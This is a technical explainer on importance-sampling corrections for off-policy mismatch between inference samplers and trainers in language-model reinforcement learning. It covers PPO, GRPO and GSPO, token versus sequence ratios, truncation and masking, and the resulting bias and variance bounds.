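# Importance sampling corrections for off-policy mismatch in language-model reinforcement learning

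## How language-model reinforcement learning becomes off-policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. To write a response, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses. The model answers a prompt, a grader or an automatic check gives the answer a numerical reward, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more probable. Researchers call the model a *policy* when they treat it as a rule for choosing tokens. Training is *on-policy* if the responses come from the policy being updated, and *off-policy* if they come from a different one.

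Large training systems rarely meet the on-policy condition exactly, because they split the work between two programs. The *sampler*, an inference engine built for speed such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the responses and assigns them probabilities $q$. The *trainer*, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes gradients on the same responses using its own probabilities $p$. Yao, Liu and colleagues reported that $p$ and $q$ differ slightly even when both programs hold the same weights, and in many systems the weights differ too.

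### The policy gradient and its assumption

Let $y$ be a response with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, let $R(y)$ be its reward, and let the *prefix* $h_t$ be the prompt together with all tokens before $y_t$. Training tries to raise the average reward. Its gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the average fastest, is

$$\nabla \sum_y p(y)R(y)=\sum_y p(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[R(y)\sum_t s_t\Big],\qquad s_t=\nabla\log p(y_t\mid h_t).$$

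The middle step uses only the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$. The vector $s_t$ is the *score* of a token, and moving the weights along it makes that token more probable at that prefix. So the update adds up scores, each multiplied by how well the response did.

Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so the trainer averages over a batch. This average estimates the expression on the right only if each response is sampled with probability $p(y)$, the trainer's own probability. The code does not check this assumption, and it computes a gradient of the same shape when the responses come from $q$ instead.

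In practice the trainer multiplies scores by an *advantage* $A_t$ instead of the raw reward. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, which is roughly the reward expected at that point. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate less noisy, and on-policy it adds no bias because the mean score at any prefix is zero: $\sum_v p_v\nabla\log p_v=\nabla\sum_v p_v=\nabla 1=0$, where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This result also holds only if the tokens are sampled from $p$.

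The score averages to zero under the trainer's distribution but generally not under the sampler's, as an example with two tokens shows. Suppose the trainer has $p=(0.6,\,0.4)$ and the sampler has $q=(0.5,\,0.5)$, and a single weight $z$ sets the trainer's probability of the first token through the logistic function. The score, which is the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $z$, is $0.4$ for the first token and $-0.6$ for the second. Its average is $0.6\times0.4-0.4\times0.6=0$ under $p$ and $0.5\times0.4-0.5\times0.6=-0.1$ under $q$. Now give both tokens an advantage of $+1$, so that neither is better. The expected update is zero on-policy, but with the sampler's draws it lowers $z$ on average and moves the trainer towards the sampler's even split. An advantage of $-1$ on both tokens moves the trainer away from it. This nonzero expected update, which depends on the rewards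 only through their mean, is called the *drift*.

Importance sampling is the textbook repair. For any quantity $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[f(y)]=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,f(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,f(y)\Big],$$

provided $q$ is positive wherever $p$ is. Each sample gets a weight equal to the *importance ratio* $p/q$. In the example the ratios are $1.2$ and $0.8$, and the weighted mean score is $0.5\times1.2\times0.4-0.5\times0.8\times0.6=0$, as it should be. For a whole response the exact weight is the product of the ratios of all its tokens, as Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, derives (verl is a widely used open-source training library). Many systems weight each token by its own ratio instead, which is an approximation.

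### PPO and GRPO

Ratios entered language-model training for a reason that has nothing to do with inference engines. Sampling is slow, so it pays to take several gradient steps on each batch, but after one step the trainer is no longer the policy that wrote the data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reported that repeated steps on the plain policy-gradient loss often lead to destructively large updates. Their algorithm, PPO, maximises

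$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(r_tA_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big],\qquad r_t=\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid h_t)},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $p_{\text{old}}$ for the policy before the updates began. The gradient of $r_tA_t$ is $r_tA_ts_t$, so the ratio acts as an importance weight on the token. The clip then limits how far the update can go. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has risen by more than 20 per cent, and a token with negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20 per cent. There is no limit in the other direction: a token with negative advantage and a ratio of 3 enters the update with weight 3. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, accordingly rewrite the clip as a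 mask that depends on the sign of the advantage.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with a clip at $\epsilon=0.2$ and $-0.39$ with neither a clip nor a penalty, so the clip evidently matters. In the original algorithm, $p_{\text{old}}$ is both the policy that collected the data and the anchor from which the clip measures movement. In language-model systems, these are two different policies.

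PPO usually gets its advantages from a critic, a second network that predicts the reward still to come; *COPC* (2026) sets out this version for asynchronous training. The critic is typically as large as the policy itself, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops it. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. In the form that *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) gives, the advantage of response $i$ is

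$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is here the reward and $G$ the group size. If two of eight responses are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every token of a right answer gets $+1.73$ and every token of a wrong one $-0.58$. Since a response has value only relative to its peers, GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The clipped ratio stays, and its purpose is the same: *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as approximating the update that responses from the current policy would have given.

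Subtracting the group mean does not remove the drift, because it makes the advantages average zero for the prompt but not for each prefix, as Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. The expected advantage is positive halfway through a solution that is going well and negative after a mistake, and these are the prefixes from which the model has something to learn.

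### Why the sampler and the trainer disagree

Computers store fractions with a fixed number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme case: $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals. A language model's computation consists largely of long sums. The programs that compute them on a graphics chip, called *kernels*, split each sum into pieces and combine the pieces in some order. The inference engine and the trainer generally use different kernels.

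Even a single engine can give different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines attributes this to batch size, which varies with the load on the server and changes how the kernels split up their sums. It rejects the usual explanation, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, because computing a language model's output rarely involves any operation whose order is random, and an identical batch gives an identical result. In a test on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different texts, although the model always took the most probable token and should have produced the same text each time. All the texts agreed for the first 102 tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) still lists operations of random order among the causes, along with batch size and differing kernels,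 but they are probably a minor cause in the sampler's computation.

Any harm from the mismatch between sampler and trainer probably comes from the few tokens to which they assign very different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* compares the two engines on one sentence from a mathematics solution by Qwen3-8B and finds nearly equal log-probabilities at most positions. At one position, however, the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most probable token was a colon and a line break. In training runs with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap per batch was small, but the largest gaps in log-probability were near 1.0, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 2.7 or 0.37, depending on the direction.

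Low precision widens the gap between sampler and trainer. To save time and memory, many systems run the sampler with 8-bit numbers (FP8) and the trainer with 16-bit ones (BF16). Li and colleagues measured a gap of about 0.02 nats per token, or about 2 per cent in probability, for an 8-bit sampler and less than 0.001 nats for a 16-bit one. The gap can also grow in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through a few selected subnetworks, called experts. Because each expert is either used or not, a difference in the last digit can send a token through different experts and change its probability by a lot. Guan and colleagues also list the way a model is split across several chips as a cause.

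All of this is *training-inference mismatch*, a gap between $p$ and $q$ at identical weights. *Staleness* is the gap that arises when the sampler used older weights than the trainer now has, and it would exist even with perfect arithmetic. In asynchronous training, the sampler keeps generating while the trainer keeps updating, and the sampler receives new weights only occasionally. A long response may begin under one version of the weights and end two versions later. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes systems that therefore record, for each token, the version that generated it and its log-probability at that time. Even a synchronous system has a little staleness if it takes several gradient steps per batch, which is the case PPO was designed for.

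### Faults that no ratio repairs

With the causes described so far, the trainer still has the right tokens, the right value of $q$ for each, and a batch that the sampler drew without interference, so dividing $p$ by $q$ is at least the right thing to compute. Li and colleagues identify several faults for which that ratio is wrong, and assign them to the system's engineers rather than to the algorithm.

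The sampler may return the wrong $q$. Many engines adjust the probabilities before drawing, for example with *top-p* sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a chosen total and rescales their probabilities. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the total is 0.8. The engine then keeps the first two tokens and draws them with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375. If it returns 0.5 for the first token, the importance ratio is 25% too large. The other two tokens have $q=0$, so they are never drawn and no weight can correct for their absence. Yao and colleagues found that version 1 of vLLM, then new, did not return the adjusted probabilities, so they patched the engine.

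The trainer and the sampler may also process different tokens. Software agents, which call tools and run over many turns, often pass text instead of token IDs, so the trainer has to tokenize the text again. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of the word "HAVING", which the model may have generated as H + AVING but the trainer splits into HAV + ING. Software also parses tool calls and writes them out again with different spacing, sometimes correcting the model's errors. The trainer then computes gradients for tokens that the sampler never drew, and no per-token ratio can correct that. Keeping the original token IDs, which vLLM has been able to return since version 0.10.2, fixes the problem.

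Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) reduces this to one rule, never to re-encode decoded tokens, and describes a case where that rule is not enough. Some agents replace dozens of turns of their own history with a summary as they go. The next tokens then follow a prefix that no sampled trajectory contains, so the ratio for the whole trajectory is undefined. The workaround is to treat everything up to the last edit as a fixed prompt and train only on what comes after, which can be a few hundred tokens out of tens of thousands.

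Finally, the responses included in a batch can depend on how they turned out. If a system fills its batches with whichever responses finish first, short ones are over-represented, even when $p=q$ and every ratio is exactly 1. A milder case is common in GRPO. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong has zero advantage, so *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) collects samples with nonzero advantage until the batch is full. The discarded groups would have contributed no policy gradient anyway, so the rule mainly changes how much each prompt counts. Sources disagree on how to handle such selection. Li (2025), in *Rollout Correction*, verl's usage guide, lists filtered data among the situations that importance weights and rejection can handle, whereas Li and colleagues want batches assembled without regard to outcome. The latter seems right unless someone can write down the probability that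 a given response survives the filter, because the ratio $p/q$ does not include it.

### Capping, masking and the effective sample size

Even where the ratio is the right correction, using it unmodified can make the gradient noisy over finite batches. For example, a token with $p=0.30$ and $q=0.05$ has a ratio of 6. The sampler draws it once in twenty times on average, and each time it does, the token's contribution to the gradient is weighted six times as heavily as that of a token with a ratio of 1.

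*Truncated importance sampling* (TIS) caps the weight at a constant $C$, giving $\min(p/q,\,C)$. *Masked importance sampling* (MIS) uses the ratio unchanged within a permitted range and sets the weight to zero outside it. The range can have a lower limit as well as an upper one. With an upper limit of 2, the token above gets weight 2 under TIS and weight 0 under MIS. The default limit is 2 in verl and, according to the *Training-Inference-Mismatch* documentation, in Swift, another training library. Li's guide gives 1.5 to 5 as the typical range of limits for single tokens.

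The *effective sample size* measures how much of a batch still counts after weighting. As a fraction of the batch, with $w$ for the weight, Swift defines it as

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{(\mathbb{E}_q[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]}.$$

It is 1 when all weights are equal and near zero when a few dominate. For the untruncated ratio the mean weight is 1 and the formula reduces to $1/\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$. In the two-token vocabulary that is $1/1.04$, or 0.96, so the correction costs almost nothing there. For the rare token, lump all other tokens together, with $p=0.70$, $q=0.95$ and a ratio of 0.74:

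| Rule | Weight of the rare token | Its expected share (correct: 0.30) | Mean weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full ratio | 6 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Cap at 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Mask above 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The full ratio is correct on average but reduces the effective sample size to less than half the batch. The cap restores most of that loss, but the token then contributes only a third of what it should. The mask removes the token, which hurts if the token was informative and helps if its extreme ratio was a sign that something had gone wrong with it. Effective sample size measures how even the weights are, not whether they are right, so even uncorrected data have a perfect effective sample size. A high value after truncation is therefore no evidence that the truncated estimate is close to the true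 one.

When the loss has the form weight times log-probability times advantage, the trainer must treat the weight as a constant during differentiation. Otherwise, as Li shows, the gradient includes an extra term, $\log p\,\nabla w$, which belongs to a different objective. In verl, a zero weight changes only the coefficient, while the library's separate rejection mechanism removes the token or response from the loss mask.

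### Three probabilities for every token

With staleness and mismatch both present, a token has three probabilities that matter: $q$, from the sampler when it drew the token; $p_{\text{old}}$, from the trainer at the sampler's weights; and $p_\theta$, from the trainer now. The importance ratio factors exactly:

$$\frac{p_\theta}{q}=\underbrace{\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{mismatch ratio}}\times\underbrace{\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{update ratio}}.$$

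The *mismatch ratio* compares two engines at the same weights, and the *update ratio* compares two sets of weights in the same engine. PPO's formula uses only one old policy, so a system has to choose which probability to put in the denominator. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* distinguishes *recomputation*, in which the trainer evaluates the sampled tokens again and divides by $p_{\text{old}}$, from *bypass*, in which it skips that pass and divides by the $q$ that the sampler reported.

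The *decoupled* form uses both. It comes from Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, who noticed that the importance weight needs the policy that collected the data, while the clip needs only some recent policy from which to measure movement. Their objective, in the present notation, is

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}\,\min\big(r_tA_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad r_t=\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}.$$

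If $\epsilon$ is infinite, $p_{\text{old}}$ cancels and the ordinary importance-weighted objective remains.

Suppose the sampler gave a token probability 0.20, the old trainer gives it 0.30, and after some updates the new trainer gives it 0.33. The mismatch ratio is 1.50, the update ratio 1.10, and the product 1.65. With $\epsilon=0.2$ and no cap on the weights:

| Form | Ratio subject to the clip | Gradient weight, positive advantage | Gradient weight, negative advantage |
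|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Bypass | 1.65 | 0 | 1.65 |
| Decoupled | 1.10 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Recomputation weights the token as if the old trainer had sampled it, which ignores the disagreement between the engines. Bypass uses the correct ratio, 1.65, but also clips on it. The trainer has raised the token's probability by only 10 per cent, but clipping is based on a 65 per cent increase, so the token drops out of the update if its advantage is positive. The decoupled form weights by 1.65 and clips on 1.10. Li classes plain recomputation as an implementation mistake and the other two forms as mathematically correct, though those two evidently do not train on the same tokens.

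Hilton and colleagues tested the decoupled form on 16 video games, holding data back for a fixed number of iterations before using them. Performance suffered little until the data were about eight iterations old (more than 500,000 game steps). When a single old policy filled both roles, even slight staleness hurt, whichever of the two policies was used. This is good evidence for separating the roles when data are stale, but it does not show whether separating them helps when engines compute different probabilities from identical weights.

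The decoupled form requires an extra pass through the trainer while it still has the sampler's weights. This is often impossible in asynchronous systems, because the trainer has updated its weights by the time a long response arrives. Guan and colleagues observe that systems then use a later version as $p_{\text{old}}$. Suppose that later version gives the token 0.32. The two factors become 1.60 and 1.03. Their product is still 1.65, but part of the staleness is now in the ratio meant to capture only the mismatch, so a cap or mask on that ratio acts on both.

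## Four importance ratios: what each corrects and what it costs

A response of $T$ tokens has $T$ token ratios,

$$\rho_t=\frac{p(y_t\mid h_t)}{q(y_t\mid h_t)},$$

and the trainer has to turn them into one weight for each token's score. Four ways of doing this are common:

| Ratio | Weight on the score of token $t$ | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Token | $\rho_t$ | the token |
| Cumulative | $\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_t$ | the token and its prefix |
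| Product | $\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T=p(y)/q(y)$ | the whole response |
| Geometric mean | $(\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T)^{1/T}$ | the whole response, averaged |

A two-token response is enough to distinguish the four ratios. Suppose the vocabulary is *a* and *b*, and at each position the trainer gives *a* a probability of 0.6 while the sampler gives it 0.5. The reward is 1 for *aa* and 0 for every other response. The trainer has a separate parameter for each position, which sets the probability of *a* through the logistic function. Its expected reward is $0.6\times0.6=0.36$, and the derivative with respect to either parameter is $0.6\times0.4\times0.6=0.144$, so an estimate from the sampler's data should average 0.144. Only *aa* contributes to that estimate. The sampler generates *aa* with probability 0.25, and each of its tokens has a score of 0.4, so the expected update to each parameter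 is $0.25\times0.4=0.1$ times the weight on the corresponding token.

| Ratio | Weight on first token | Weight on second token | Update to first parameter (correct: 0.144) | Update to second parameter (correct: 0.144) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Token | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Cumulative | 1.20 | 1.44 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| Product | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
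| Geometric mean | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

Only the product gives the correct update for both parameters. The token ratio makes both updates too small. The second parameter's update is too small because the sampler reaches the prefix *a* half the time, while the trainer would reach it 60 per cent of the time. The first parameter's is too small because, after a first *a*, the sampler earns the reward half the time, while the trainer would earn it 60 per cent of the time. The cumulative ratio corrects for the prefix but not the continuation. The geometric mean equals the token ratio here only because both tokens have the same ratio.

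### The token ratio and the prefix

The same thing happens at any length. Let $d_q(h)$ be the probability that the sampler arrives at prefix $h$, and $d_p(h)$ the probability that the trainer would. For any quantity $f$ that depends only on a prefix and the next token,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\rho_t f]=\sum_h d_q(h)\sum_v q(v\mid h)\,\frac{p(v\mid h)}{q(v\mid h)}\,f(h,v)=\sum_h d_q(h)\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}[f(h,v)].$$

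The per-token ratio cancels the sampler's probability of the next token but leaves its probability of the prefix, where the on-policy average has $d_p(h)$. If the sampler is half as likely as the trainer to open a solution with a certain substitution, every token after the substitution enters the average half as often as it should, no matter how accurate that token's own ratio is.

*Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs*, an explanatory essay, distinguishes mismatches in the action (the next token), the state (the prefix), and the value (the expected reward if the current policy wrote the rest). The token ratio corrects only the action mismatch. PPO leaves the other two uncorrected and relies on its clip to keep them small.

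The prefix error can grow with every token. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest *total variation distance* between trainer and sampler at any prefix, meaning half the sum, over the vocabulary, of the absolute differences in probability. Both programs start from the same prompt, so before the first token there is no difference in prefixes. Each token adds at most $\varepsilon$, which makes the distance between the two prefix distributions at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$ before token $t$. If the expected product of advantage and score is never larger than $M$ at any prefix, the error in the $t$-th term of the gradient is at most $2(t-1)\varepsilon M$, and over the whole response

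$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}2(t-1)\,\varepsilon M=T(T-1)\,\varepsilon M.$$

In a series of posts extending *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li et al., 2025), Li and Liu (2025) put the bias of token-level weighting at the order of $T^2$ times the largest divergence at any token. Errors about the continuation grow with the $T-t$ remaining tokens in the same way that errors about the prefix grow with the $t-1$ earlier ones.

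Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a related bound for the training objective. PPO-style training maximises a surrogate for expected reward, built from token ratios, and the bound limits how far a gain in the surrogate can differ from the gain in reward. The sampler's advantages average zero under the sampler, so with rewards between 0 and 1 their average under the trainer is at most $2\varepsilon$. Combined with the prefix shift, this gives an error of at most $4(t-1)\varepsilon^2$ at token $t$ and $2T(T-1)\varepsilon^2$ in total. Since $\varepsilon^2$ is at most half the largest per-token Kullback–Leibler divergence, a divergence of 0.0001 gives a bound of about 1,677 for a response of 4,096 tokens. No reward exceeds 1, so a bound this large guarantees nothing, and even the tightest replacement in the paper is about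 4.

These bounds are worst cases, which the bias reaches only if the two policies differ by the full $\varepsilon$ at every prefix and all the errors add up in the same direction. The quadratic growth also stops eventually, because total variation distance cannot exceed 1. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the prefix term reaches its maximum after about 1,000 tokens, and the bound then grows only linearly with length. A bound of 1,677 is therefore a reason to distrust the guarantee, but it doesn't estimate the actual bias.

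According to Li and Liu, the token-level bias is tolerable if policy updates are the only source of mismatch, because the clip can limit those updates. They consider the bias intolerable when expert switching or differences between the engines add substantially to the mismatch. This is plausible, since a gap between engines exists before the first update and limiting the size of updates can't shrink it.

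### The product and its second moment

The product $w=p(y)/q(y)$ is the exact importance weight for a whole response, so it has none of this bias, as Li and Liu confirm. Its drawback is that it varies widely from one response to another.

The right measure of that spread for a single token is the *chi-squared divergence*,

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_q[\rho_t^2]-1=\mathbb{E}_q[(\rho_t-1)^2],$$

the average squared deviation of the ratio from 1. If $\chi^2$ is the same at every prefix, averaging over the last token multiplies the second moment of everything before it by $1+\chi^2$. The same step then applies to the token before, and so on back to the prompt:

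$$\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]=(1+\chi^2)^T.$$

When the divergence varies, its largest value gives an upper bound of the same form, and Li and Liu state the result this way.

A $\chi^2$ of 0.001 arises when token ratios typically deviate from 1 by about 3 per cent, or when one token in a thousand has a ratio of 2 and the rest have a ratio of 1. At 4,096 tokens, the second moment is $1.001^{4096}\approx60$. The effective sample size is the batch size divided by the second moment, so a batch of 1,024 responses counts as about 17. At 16,384 tokens, the second moment is about 13 million.

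If the log-ratios vary independently from token to token, the logarithm of the product is roughly normal. At 4,096 tokens, the median response then has a weight of only 0.13, and about 2 per cent of responses carry half of the total weight. At 16,384 tokens, about one response in 40,000 carries that half. A batch of 1,024 responses will usually contain none of these, so the estimate will usually be far too small, even though it is correct on average. verl's chi-squared metric for whole responses, which Li defines as the mean squared product minus 1, can also understate the mismatch, because the mean over a batch misses the responses that dominate the true value.

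The second moment is very sensitive to the size of the mismatch. Li, Zhou and Lan measured a gap of about 0.02 nats per token for an 8-bit sampler. If every token had a gap of that size, $\chi^2$ would be 0.0004, and the second moment would be about 5 at 4,096 tokens and 700 at 16,384. Their 16-bit sampler had a gap below 0.001 nats, so under the same assumption the second moment would stay under 1.02 even at 16,384 tokens. Real gaps are uneven, and a few tokens with extreme ratios can push $\chi^2$ well above what the average gap suggests.

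Bias and variance do different harm. Li and Liu compare estimators by the progress that a gradient step makes on a smooth objective. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $\hat g$ the estimate, $\eta$ the step size and $L$ a limit on how quickly the gradient changes. The standard inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}]\ \ge\ \eta\,g\cdot\mathbb{E}[\hat g]-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\Big(\lVert\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\rVert^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)\Big).$$

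Bias changes the first term, the direction of the average step, and more data will not remove it. Variance is multiplied by $\eta^2$, so smaller steps or larger batches can compensate for it, but both slow training.

Li and Liu therefore measure the two separately, bias by total variation and variance by $\chi^2$, and warn against substituting one for the other. In the earlier example of the rare token, where $p=0.30$ and $q=0.05$, the total variation distance is 0.25 and $\chi^2$ is 1.32. Swapping the two probabilities, so that $p=0.05$ and $q=0.30$, leaves the distance at 0.25 but lowers $\chi^2$ to 0.30. Variance becomes severe when the sampler rarely draws tokens to which the trainer gives much higher probability, and is much smaller in the opposite case.

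### When the choice matters

The token ratio is also an approximation to the product. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each ratio as $\rho_t=1+\delta_t$ and expand:

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx1+\sum_t\delta_t.$$

Differentiating the right-hand side and multiplying by the reward gives $R(y)\sum_t\rho_t s_t$, which is the token-weighted gradient. Token weighting is therefore a first-order version of the correct objective. It is accurate when products such as $\delta_i\delta_j$ are negligible, which requires small numerical differences and fresh weights. *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* gives the same expansion. Its author initially preferred the whole-response view but came to prefer the token-level one on these grounds.

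Small deviations can still add up over a long response. The exact weight on $s_t$ includes the ratios of all the other tokens, and the token ratio replaces their product with 1. To first order, this omits the sum of their deviations from 1. If the deviations are independent, their sum is typically about $\sqrt{T\chi^2}$ in size. For $\chi^2=0.001$, that is 0.3 at 100 tokens and 2 at 4,096 tokens, which is too large to neglect.

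The quantity $T\chi^2$ also controls the product, whose second moment is about $e^{T\chi^2}$. When $T\chi^2$ is far below 1, the token ratio is nearly exact and the product adds almost no noise, so it hardly matters which one a system uses. Once $T\chi^2$ passes 1, the product becomes noisy and the token ratio may become biased. The size of that bias is harder to predict, because the factor the token ratio omits averages 1 and distorts the gradient only if it is correlated with the term it should have multiplied. We should expect such a correlation after several gradient steps on the same data, because the updates are designed to raise the probability of rewarded responses. Rounding errors have no built-in connection to the reward, but they may become correlated with it if, for example, unusual reasoning contains more of the tokens on which the engines disagree.

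### The geometric mean and GSPO

Taking the $T$-th root of the product removes its exponential growth with response length. Suppose the average per-token log-ratio is 0.001. The product is $e^{1}\approx2.7$ for a 1,000-token response and $e^{4}\approx55$ for a 4,000-token response, while the geometric mean is 1.001 in both cases.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO) builds on this ratio. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, developed it at Alibaba's Qwen team and used it to train the Qwen3 models of the time. For each response it computes

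$$g(y)=\Big(\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}\Big)^{1/T}=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid h_t)}\Big)$$

and puts $g$ into PPO's clipped objective in place of the token ratio. The clip therefore accepts or drops a response as a whole. Without the clip, the contribution of a response to the gradient is

$$g(y)\,A\,\frac1T\sum_t s_t\quad\text{in GSPO},\qquad A\,\frac1T\sum_t\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid h_t)}\,s_t\quad\text{in GRPO}.$$

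GSPO gives every token of a response the same weight. Both formulas divide the trainer's current probabilities by its earlier ones, so they contain the update ratio, not the mismatch ratio.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues object to token ratios because each uses a single draw from its next-token distribution, whereas importance sampling relies on averaging over many draws. They argue that the token weights fail to correct the distribution and add noise that accumulates over long responses. The concern about noise is fair, but a weight from a single draw is correct on average, as the derivation of the token ratio shows, and the averaging takes place across the batch. The whole-response ratio also uses a single draw, since it is computed from one sampled response.

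"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" also argues that the unit of correction should match the unit of reward, which is the whole response. That is a good argument for using the product of the token ratios, but GSPO uses their geometric mean because without normalisation a few tokens could swing the ratio dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges.

The experiments used a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, with four gradient updates per batch. After one update, the model activated about 10 per cent different experts for the same response. According to Zheng, Liu and colleagues, this made the token ratios fluctuate so much that GRPO failed to converge properly. GRPO needed *routing replay*, in which the trainer records the experts that the old policy selected and reuses them when it computes the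 ratios. GSPO trained stably without replay. With the same compute and number of prompts, it also reached higher training reward and better benchmark scores in mathematics and programming than GRPO with replay, even though the team had carefully tuned GRPO's clipping range.

Averaging explains at least part of that robustness. An expert switch may raise the probability of some tokens and lower that of others, and across thousands of tokens much of this cancels. Averaging also dilutes extreme cases. Li, Liu and colleagues describe a switch that leaves a token with a probability of 0.9 in the sampler and 0.001 in the trainer. That token alone divides the product of the ratios by 900, whatever the response length, but it lowers their geometric mean only from 1 to 0.998 in a 4,096-token response and to 0.9998 in a 32,768-token response.

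*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) and *VESPO* (2026) correctly argue that the normalised ratio is no longer the correction that importance sampling calls for. In the 4,000-token example, the unbiased weight is 55, but GSPO applies 1.001.

GSPO's weight barely changes the gradient because its clipping range is so narrow. Zheng, Liu and colleagues set the limits at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO, so a response within GSPO's limits has a weight between 0.9997 and 1.0004. In practice, GSPO is an ordinary policy gradient with a filter on whole responses. The filter is strict about the average token ratio but loose about the product of the token ratios, which can reach about 1.5 at 1,000 tokens and 5 at 4,000 before hitting the upper limit. GSPO clipped about 100 times as large a share of tokens as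 GRPO did and still learned faster, which its developers take as evidence that token-level gradients are noisy.

An ablation supports the view that GSPO's gains come from its clip, which drops whole responses whose probability has changed too much. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with this clip, once with the importance weight and once without. The two learning curves mostly overlapped. GSPO's success is therefore evidence for dropping such responses, but we can infer little from it about whether the geometric mean is a good importance weight.

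Other critics say that GSPO is too coarse. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that using one ratio for all tokens obscures which tokens deserve credit, and that the tight clipping may slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO does not distinguish between segments of a reasoning trace. The complaint about credit seems misplaced when GSPO is compared with GRPO, which also gives every token in a response the same advantage. A token ratio measures how far a token's probability has moved, not how much the token helped. For tasks in which advantages differ between tokens, such as conversations over many turns, Zheng, Liu and colleagues offer a variant of GSPO that uses per-token advantages but keeps the common ratio. GSPO remains in use, for example in *ACLArena* (2026), which applies it at every stage of a sequence of agent-training tasks.

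Zheng, Liu and colleagues suggest that GSPO may also help with mismatch between engines. They expect whole-response likelihoods to be robust enough to differences in precision that the trainer could use the sampler's probabilities directly instead of recomputing them, but they offer this only as an intuition and don't demonstrate it.

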